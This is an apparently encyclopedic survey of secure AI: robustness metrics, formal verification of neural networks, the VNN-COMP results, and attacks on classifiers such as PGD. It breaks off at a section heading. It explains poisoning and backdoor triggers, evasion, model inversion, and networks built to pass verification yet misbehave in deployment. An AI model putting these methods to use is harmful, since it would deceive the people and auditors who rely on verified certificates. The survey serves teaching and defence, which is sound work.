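# Secure AI: how the robustness, trustworthiness, transparency and fairness of machine-learning models are measured in high-risk uses

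## What secure AI means and what it sets out to measure

Secure AI is the engineering practice of making machine-learning models dependable in high-risk uses, and of showing by measurement that they are dependable. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A use is high-risk if an error or an attack can seriously harm people, for example by killing them or depriving them of their liberty or livelihood. Such uses occur in medicine, policing, welfare, transport and defence, among other fields. Laws have their own definitions of high risk and attach duties to them. Secure AI draws on computer security, statistics, software engineering and psychology, and its literature can be hard to read because these fields use the same words differently.

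A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, one might read chest scans and flag those that seem to show a tumour, so that a radiologist looks at them first. Suppose its developer tests it on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. It flags 40 of those 50 scans and 40 of the 950 healthy ones. It is therefore right about 950 scans, an accuracy of 95%, but a program that never flags anything would be just as accurate, because it would be right about all 950 healthy scans.

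In *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022) point out that accuracy describes how a model does on one test dataset at the time of development. A careful developer would report hits and false alarms separately, but the radiologist also needs to know whether somebody could alter a scan so that the tumour goes unflagged, whether the figures hold at a hospital with different scanners, whether the missed tumours fall mostly on one group of patients, and whether a low confidence score beside a flag is a reason to look twice. Turri and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them. It had high accuracy but failed on cows anywhere else, and more testing on cows in fields would never have exposed the fault.

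### The properties

*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as how well an algorithm or a whole system copes with errors while it runs, faulty inputs, or data it has not seen before. This covers a driving system that learned in sunshine and now meets rain, an attacker who wears patterned glasses to get past a face recogniser, and an image so large that the recogniser hangs. Calling a model robust therefore means little without saying what it is robust against. Separate tests have developed for adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that an attacker chooses, and for robustness to distribution shift, which concerns differences between the training data and the data the model meets in use. Robustness to distribution shift overlaps with what statisticians call generalization, the ability to make accurate predictions about unseen data.

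Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that a property holds for every input within a stated range, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. Li and colleagues relate the two through the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this quantity. If an attacker has fooled the model with a change of size 5, the minimum is 5 or less. A proof that no change smaller than 2 can alter the answer gives a lower bound. The true value for that input is therefore between 2 and 5, and it takes both methods to find the gap between the bounds. Software engineers also use "verification" more loosely, for checking that code runs properly and is free of bugs.

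Transparency means disclosing information about a system over its whole life, from the origin of its data to its behaviour in use. Explainability is narrower and concerns how a model reaches a decision. A hospital might publish everything about the training scans and still be unable to tell a patient why the model flagged her.

Engineers measure fairness by comparing a model's results across groups. They may compare how often the model selects members of each group, how often it makes errors about them, or whether a given score means the same thing for each group. The choice of measure matters because the tumour classifier could be equally accurate for men and women even if most of its errors about women are missed tumours and most of its errors about men are false alarms.

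Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A radiologist can trust a bad model or ignore a good one. A hospital should want appropriate reliance, which means the radiologist follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. To do that, she needs a signal of when to doubt the model, usually a confidence score. The score helps only if the developer has calibrated it, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Turri and colleagues note that confidence scores often go unverified.

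### Accident and attack

AI safety deals with unintended harm, while AI security deals with harm that an adversary causes deliberately. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental corruption, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. This works well against noise but fails against an eavesdropper who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against her, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

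The same difference applies to measuring models. To learn how the scan classifier copes with ordinary image noise, a tester can add random noise to many scans and report the share it still classifies correctly. An attacker chooses the noise deliberately. If one noise pattern in a billion makes the classifier miss the tumour, the random test will almost certainly not find it, but a search that uses the model's own mathematics may find it quickly. Average performance under likely conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the model performs in the worst case.

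Safety and security can exist without each other. Lin and colleagues mention a car that drives safely in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely, and a medical system that protects its data from theft but is unsafe because of its biases. They also show how a security failure can cause a safety failure, since an attacker who hijacks the car can crash it. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, makes much the same distinction between inherent and adversarial risk, though he counts cybersecurity flaws in the platform a model runs on as inherent. Usage is not settled. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 puts malicious use under safety. As a name for the discipline, "secure AI" covers accidents as well as attacks, so it is broader than what Lin and colleagues call "AI security".

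### Threat models and kinds of attack

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Two robustness figures cannot be compared without one. The security researcher Nicolas Papernot argued at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) that cryptography made no progress until researchers formally specified the interaction between adversary and defender, and that machine learning might benefit in the same way.

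*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the fullest common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goal may be to break availability (users cannot get timely answers), integrity (the answers serve the attacker) or privacy (restricted information leaks). Capabilities include control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. The weakest capability is query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model; in a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge; grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how the system performs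 in the worst case.

For the scan classifier, one threat model might describe a fraudster who wants healthy scans flagged, can edit image files before they reach the hospital, and sees only the classifier's final answers. A test against this fraudster doesn't measure how well the classifier resists an attack by a contractor who labels the training data.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2023), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches a shorthand for attacks on AI: an adversary makes a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing.

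*Learn* covers poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data or the model itself. In the SEI's example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small mark, the trigger, and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with the mark. This kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, usually requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input. An attacker can also spread a backdoor by posting a poisoned model for others to download, and what they build on it may still respond to the trigger.

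*Do* covers evasion, in which the attacker changes the input and leaves the trained model alone. In the textbook case, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint, specially computed pattern to a photograph of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the model classified it as a gibbon. Fraudsters use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and that prosecutors accused a New Jersey man of wearing various wigs to get fake licences past the service. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimization.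 A model's resistance to computed noise is worth measuring, but it may be poor evidence of its resistance to these simpler methods.

*Reveal* covers attacks that extract a model or information about its training data. An attacker can send queries to a model that its owner sells access to, record the answers, and use them to build a copy. In model inversion, the attacker feeds random noise to a face-recognition model and adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in one identity, until a face gradually appears. In the experiment that the Software Engineering Institute describes, human observers matched that face to the right person with more than 80% accuracy. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a given record was in the training set, but if everyone in that set had cancer, the attacker then knows that the person in the record had cancer.

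Models that generate text or images are also open to misuse, which NIST lists alongside evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In misuse, the user is the attacker and tries to get round a developer's restrictions on harmful requests. Misuse roughly fits under "do" in the shorthand. Attacks that send a model inputs chosen to consume as much time and energy as possible fit less well, because the model's answers may still be correct. The shorthand works for teaching, but a test plan needs the longer taxonomy.

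### Where the discipline came from

Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, is older than the current generation of models. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. Researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks on systems that automatically generate computer worm signatures in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to compute adversarial inputs from a model's gradients, which indicate how its output responds to small changes in the input. Research then grew very fast. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) surveys twenty years of attacks, defences and standards.

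This work produced many attacks but rather little engineering guidance. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) began to address the lack of guidance after a 2019 workshop on AI for defence and national security. Its white paper *Robust and Secure AI*, by Hollen Barmer, Rachel Dzombak, Matt Gaston and five colleagues, is dated 19 January 2021. The SEI's *Our Research* summarises the paper's subject as systems that "reliably operate at expected levels of performance" in the face of uncertainty and danger. The paper covers making components and whole systems more robust, designing for the security problems peculiar to AI, and developing ways to test and analyse AI systems. Edwards (2021) reported in *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering* that it has companion papers on human-centred and scalable AI, and that all of them came from an initiative sponsored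 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Dzombak described the papers as statements of open questions, and *Robust and Secure AI* is best read as an agenda.

Gaston, who directed the SEI's AI division, gave a reason for the breadth of that agenda in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (2021). He showed 74 recorded AI incidents classified by three kinds of failure, none of which requires an attacker: the system did not behave as its designers intended, a change in its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, or nobody could adequately monitor or control it.

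The Secure AI Lab at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) works on the adversarial part of secure AI. The institute describes the lab's purpose as protecting systems from adversaries who want them to learn, do or reveal something they should not. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the institute has also helped build an open-source platform for reporting flaws, because a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products built on the same technology.

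In a second American programme, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) works with the National Security Agency's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research. GTRI (2024) says developers should build trustworthiness in "from the ground up" rather than add security to a finished algorithm. Researchers assess data before using it for training. They also look for features to which a model is unduly sensitive, and reduce the influence of those features without removing them. One fish classifier, for example, was sensitive to the fisherman's hands and the water behind him. The researchers want mathematical assurance that outputs will stay as expected within a certain range of inputs. They also try to establish where each model works well, so that users can send unsuitable inputs to a different model, which GTRI expects to cut false alarms dramatically. Jessica Inman, a senior scientist on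 the programme, wants operators to know when they should not trust an algorithm. GTRI's article reports no measurements, so it does not show how well these methods work.

The work of applying older security disciplines to AI is also unfinished. In April 2026, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) included a session on how principles such as least privilege (granting each part of a system only the access it needs) carry over to AI.

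### What makes a number a metric

Suppose a vendor claims that the tumour classifier is "92% reliable". To be a metric, that number needs a defined property, procedure, population and uncertainty. The property might be the share of real tumours that the classifier flags. The procedure covers who decided that a tumour was real and how high a score counts as a flag. The population might be 100 tumour scans from three hospitals. The uncertainty depends on the sample size. If the classifier flagged 92 of 100 tumours, a standard 95% interval runs from about 85% to 96%; with 920 of 1,000, it narrows to roughly 90% to 94%. Both intervals account only for chance variation in sampling, not for wrong labels or for a fourth hospital unlike the other three.

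The procedure for measuring robustness includes a threat model. The Software Engineering Institute asks evaluators to state the adversary's goal, realistic capabilities and knowledge, to adapt each evaluation based on earlier ones, as a motivated adversary would, and to make the results reproducible.

A number can meet all these conditions and still lack validity because it measures the wrong thing. Turri and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which used time on the platform and interactions with posts as stand-ins for social connection; its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset them. The right metric also depends on the use. In another of their examples, the military runs one vehicle detector on overhead images for two purposes. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the greater danger because they overwhelm a person who must decide quickly. In long surveillance,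 there is time to check detections, so missed vehicles matter more. A single score for the detector would hide this difference, and a developer can often improve such a score just by changing the detection threshold, without making the model better at the job.

Evidence about these properties takes several forms. A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a given range. In an attack experiment, a determined tester attacks the model and counts the successes, while a statistical test compares error rates across datasets or groups of people. Auditors examine systems already in use. Studies of human users measure whether people rely on a model when they should, and documents record what a developer built, tested and promised. Most of this evidence concerns the model alone, and tests of whole systems in the field are scarcer. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective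 Robustness*, from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown.

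## Proofs of robustness

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Formal verification, which is done by programs called verifiers, can prove whether one would.

### The verification problem

Suppose the tumour classifier flags a scan, x*. The classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score. The margin is the score for "tumour" minus the score for "healthy", so the scan stays flagged as long as the margin is above zero. A tester chooses a perturbation budget ε and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean distance, the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

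The verification problem is to prove that every input within distance ε of x* gets the same label as x*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write this as a condition on the margin, here called m:

m(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

If there are more than two labels, the condition must hold for the margin over each of the others.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the condition being checked holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the condition holds. Either property alone is of little use, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that even an attack program is a complete verifier if it returns "true" whenever it finds no adversarial input, because it will find none where none exists. Soundness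 matters more for high-risk uses, because an unsound verifier can approve an unsafe model for service, while an incomplete one only fails to approve some safe models.

Verification that is both sound and complete is hard. Most verifiers are designed for networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If it were known which neurons were on (z positive) and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the smallest margin would be easy to compute. But 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off combinations.

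That count does not prove that the problem is hard, since a method might skip most of the combinations. A better argument is that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms, such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, relu(c − a − b) is 0 when this clause holds and 1 when it fails. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so we add the term x − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 at both ends of that range and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is a small ReLU network whose output can reach 0 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

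A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody knows a method that can do this. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be turned into it. A counterexample to robustness is also quick to check, by running the network on it, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete too. Szász and colleagues cite 2017 work by Guy Katz and colleagues for this result.

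### Bounding the margin

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin instead of checking every combination. A lower bound of zero or more completes the proof, but a negative one leaves the question open because the true minimum may be higher.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces the input and each neuron's value with a range. Suppose a network has an input x between 0 and 1 and two identical neurons, and its output is relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.5. Each neuron's value lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−1, 1], because the calculation allows the first neuron to be 0 while the second is 1. Adding 0.5 gives [−0.5, 1.5]. The true output is always 0.5, but this range includes negative values, so the method cannot prove that the output is never negative. It is sound, but its bounds are loose because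 it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. For x in [0, 1], relu(x) is x, so the output is x − x + 0.5, which is exactly 0.5.

The harder case is a neuron that may be either on or off. Let x range over [−1, 1] instead. The line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above relu(x) throughout that range, and any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. To bound the output from below, the verifier uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second:

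αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, this can fall to −0.5, which is no better than the bound from intervals. With α = 0.5, it is 0 everywhere, which is just enough for a proof. The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to its use of gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

The bound of 0 is still below the true value of 0.5. If the network's constant were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the best bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. For x in [−1, 0] both neurons are off, and for x in [0, 1] both are on. In each half the linear bounds are exact, so the verifier recovers the true value. The β part of α,β-CROWN uses the constraints from such splits when computing the bounds.

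In a large network, each split can double the number of subproblems, so the worst case remains exponential. Much current research is about choosing good splits and discarding subproblems early. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for adding lookahead to any branch-and-bound verifier, and shows that a leading rule for choosing splits is a special case of this method. Clip-and-Verify removes parts of the input region that the bounds have already settled. The α,β-CROWN team reports that this can cut running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural-network controllers.

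Other verifiers use different methods. Marabou, which grew out of Katz's work, treats verification as a logic problem with arithmetic constraints. MIPVerify turns it into an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. CORA, NNV and nnenum enclose all possible values in geometric shapes and propagate those shapes through the network layer by layer.

### Certified accuracy

A proof covers only one scan, so testers run a verifier over a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness at a given ε. The true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and the robust accuracy found by attack, which is an upper bound.

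*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to be provably robust. One network classified 83.54% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly even if every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps out of 255, was 66.04%. A second network, trained for shifts of up to 8 steps, had 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. These figures are low, given that a person would barely notice the changes and the networks were trained for exactly this test.

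The verifier's time limit also affects the score. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image, and it failed to finish on 2,994 of 60,000. The first network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of images unresolved, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. A wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of 60.28% with 14.33% unresolved, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A buyer who compared the two certified accuracies would pick the first network, though the second may be more robust.

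### Certified radii and randomised smoothing

Some methods compute a certified radius for each input instead of testing one fixed ε. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calculates this radius from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If a scan has a margin of 3 and L is 5, the label cannot change within a distance of 3/5, or 0.6. This check takes milliseconds, and researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters. But L must cover the most sensitive behaviour anywhere in the network, so the certified radius is usually smaller than the true safe distance.

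Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. The user adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed model. If the original classifier returns the winning label with probability p, above one half, then no change smaller than

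R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the smoothed model's label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The formula is easiest to derive when a flat boundary separates "tumour" from "healthy" at distance d from the scan. With noise added, the scan stays on its side of the boundary with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary gives a smaller radius for the same p, so the formula holds for any classifier.

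The guarantee is probabilistic because the user has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, then put a cautious lower limit on it. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises to only about 1.9. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. If a hospital certified that model but ran the original classifier once per scan to save time, the certificate would not apply.

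The change that a radius of 0.64 allows to each pixel value also depends on the size of the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change a single value by 0.64 or spread the same distance evenly over all the values. An even spread allows a change of about 3 brightness steps out of 255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and less than half a step in a larger photograph with 150,528 values.

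### The verification competition

The best public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool that guesses must therefore be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark (a set of related tasks) so that the best tool gets 100.

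The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. A tool can therefore avoid a penalty for a false proof if no rival finds a counterexample.

In 2025, seven tools completed the competition, which had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The organisers scored it twice after finding that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. The exact check accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when rerun on the organisers' machine, and the second check allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. The results for the regular benchmarks were:

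| Tool | Score, exact check | Wrong answers, exact check | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 0 | 1600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 5 | 1360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 0 | 1218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

SobolBox's errors are the least surprising because it samples inputs and searches for violations, and its developer describes its "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound. It gave 33 wrong answers on 100 tasks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known solutions, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100.

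The other tools' errors are more worrying. All 50 properties in the SoundnessBench benchmark are false, but ordinary attacks have trouble finding the counterexamples. CORA "proved" 18 of these properties and NeuralSAT 12, and both tools received points for them under the exact check. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images, NNV came first under the exact check with 190 proofs out of 200 tasks. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to −1,140. NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors. A regulator should not accept a proof just because it came from a program described as a verifier.

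α,β-CROWN won with a clean record, but its team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 25 benchmarks, including SoundnessBench and the CIFAR-100 set. All teams could also tune their tools before the organisers released the final tasks.

The largest network in 2025 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its tasks, proving 17 and finding a counterexample for the other. But those tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, so the network's size is a poor guide to their difficulty. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the same tool settled only 125 of 200 tasks, even though each pixel value could change by at most 1 step out of 255. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy tasks from this set.

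Some properties cover whole regions of inputs rather than small changes to one input. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has ten properties that apply to regions of flight conditions, and it tests them on 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some tasks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. Engineers can now run this kind of check in commercial software, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) demonstrates in MATLAB.

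Proofs for other benchmarks can be narrow. One benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera that are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another covers chatbot safety, for example whether a classifier recognises when a user asks if the chatbot is human. The verified network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input is a list of 30 numbers that a separate, unverified language model produces to represent the sentence. A proof covers a box of such lists around the rewordings that the designers generated. A user's own rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

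The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2344.0 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular tasks. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6 points, and PyRAT came third with 1813.6. A team at Stony Brook University had produced Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong answers by Agate, 94 by NeuralSAT, 58 by nnenum and one by α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

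The organisers also now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the network's output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether such a borderline counterexample is valid still depends on how the machine runs the network. In the longer term, they want tools to output their proofs in a form that a separate program can check.

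### The verified network and the deployed one

The main objection to formal verification concerns rounding. Verifiers normally analyse a network as if it computed with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 has no exact representation and can round down to 2^53. Working from left to right, a computer then gets 0 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 but 1 for 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and how a processor divides the work, and can vary between runs.

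Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can make a verifier's result wrong. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified that certain images had no adversarial neighbours within the budget, but they found such neighbours by running the networks in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The images were close to the limit of what the verifier would accept as robust, so small rounding errors were enough to change the result.

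Careful verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the true real-number result always lies inside. Szász and colleagues prove that such a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and still be unsound for the deployed one. In the sum above, a verifier that adds in the second order gets a lower and an upper bound of exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers, but a deployed program that adds in the first order gets 0. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed program still gets 0.

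They also show that an attacker who supplies the network can exploit the gap by building one that passes verification but behaves quite differently in a particular deployment environment. All the verifiers they tested failed on such networks. The attack requires control over the network and enough knowledge of the environment, so it mainly threatens organisations that verify models obtained from others. For them, a certificate is incomplete unless it covers the hardware and software that run the network.

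One way to deal with floating-point rounding errors is to use a different arithmetic. Szász and colleagues describe fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers and can avoid floating point altogether. Both approaches require the developer to deploy the network in that form, so they do not make certificates reliable for floating-point networks already in use.

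Murray keeps floating-point arithmetic but changes the certification check. The ordinary Lipschitz check requires the margin to exceed L × ε. Murray's check also requires the margin to be large enough to absorb, on top of L × ε, the largest rounding error that could occur anywhere within distance ε of the input. It therefore certifies fewer inputs, but its certificates hold for the network as it runs in floating point.

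Murray's experiments help to show when the objection matters in practice. For three normally trained image classifiers, an earlier certifier that assumed real arithmetic issued false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use for these models, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates, though it could have missed some. Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the earlier certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

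Rounding is thus a small concern at ordinary radii for a developer who trained the model and trusts its weights, but a serious one for a hospital that downloads a model from a stranger. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It lost few certified inputs except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method covers only dense feed-forward networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but nobody has verified the Python program that issues the certificates. The theory also assumes standard floating-point rounding, so anyone relying on a certificate has to confirm that the deployed hardware and software follow it.

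## Attack experiments on classifiers

Most published robustness figures come from attack experiments, because an attack can run on almost any model, including many too large for a verifier. The tester attacks every input in a test set and counts how many the model still classifies correctly.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unchanged inputs. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it using d*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an input x, or 0 if the model already misclassifies x. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of inputs with d*(x) > ε.

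An attack usually finds a perturbation that fools the model, but not necessarily the smallest one. Suppose an attack on five tumour scans succeeds with changes of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 9 brightness steps. At a budget of 4 steps, the model still classifies two of the five scans correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 40%. If a better attack fools the fourth scan with a change of 3 steps, the figure drops to 20%. Further attacks may lower it again but cannot raise it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a high figure may result from a strong model or a weak attack.

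*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks look for any change to the input, up to a given size ε, that causes an error, so they measure robust accuracy only at that ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, which gives an estimate of robust accuracy for every ε at once.

### Projected gradient descent

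The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original scan, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model gets further from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that label.
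3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which indicates for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
4. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

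In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, one round is:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an attack with 50 steps of size 1/255 and limited the total change to each pixel to 8/255. A pixel with a brightness of 120 on the 0–255 scale could therefore end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

A simple model shows why such faint changes can do so much damage. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who moves each pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by about 4.7, because the effects add up. Moving each pixel up or down at random by the same amount typically changes the margin by about 0.01, because most of the effects cancel.

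A single large step would be enough for this model. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used on the panda photograph, takes only that step. In a real network the gradient changes as the input changes, so a direction that increases the classifier's loss at first may stop doing so partway through the step. PGD therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

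The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same procedure. The developer runs an attack such as PGD during training and fits the model to the correct labels for the altered images.

### Gradient masking

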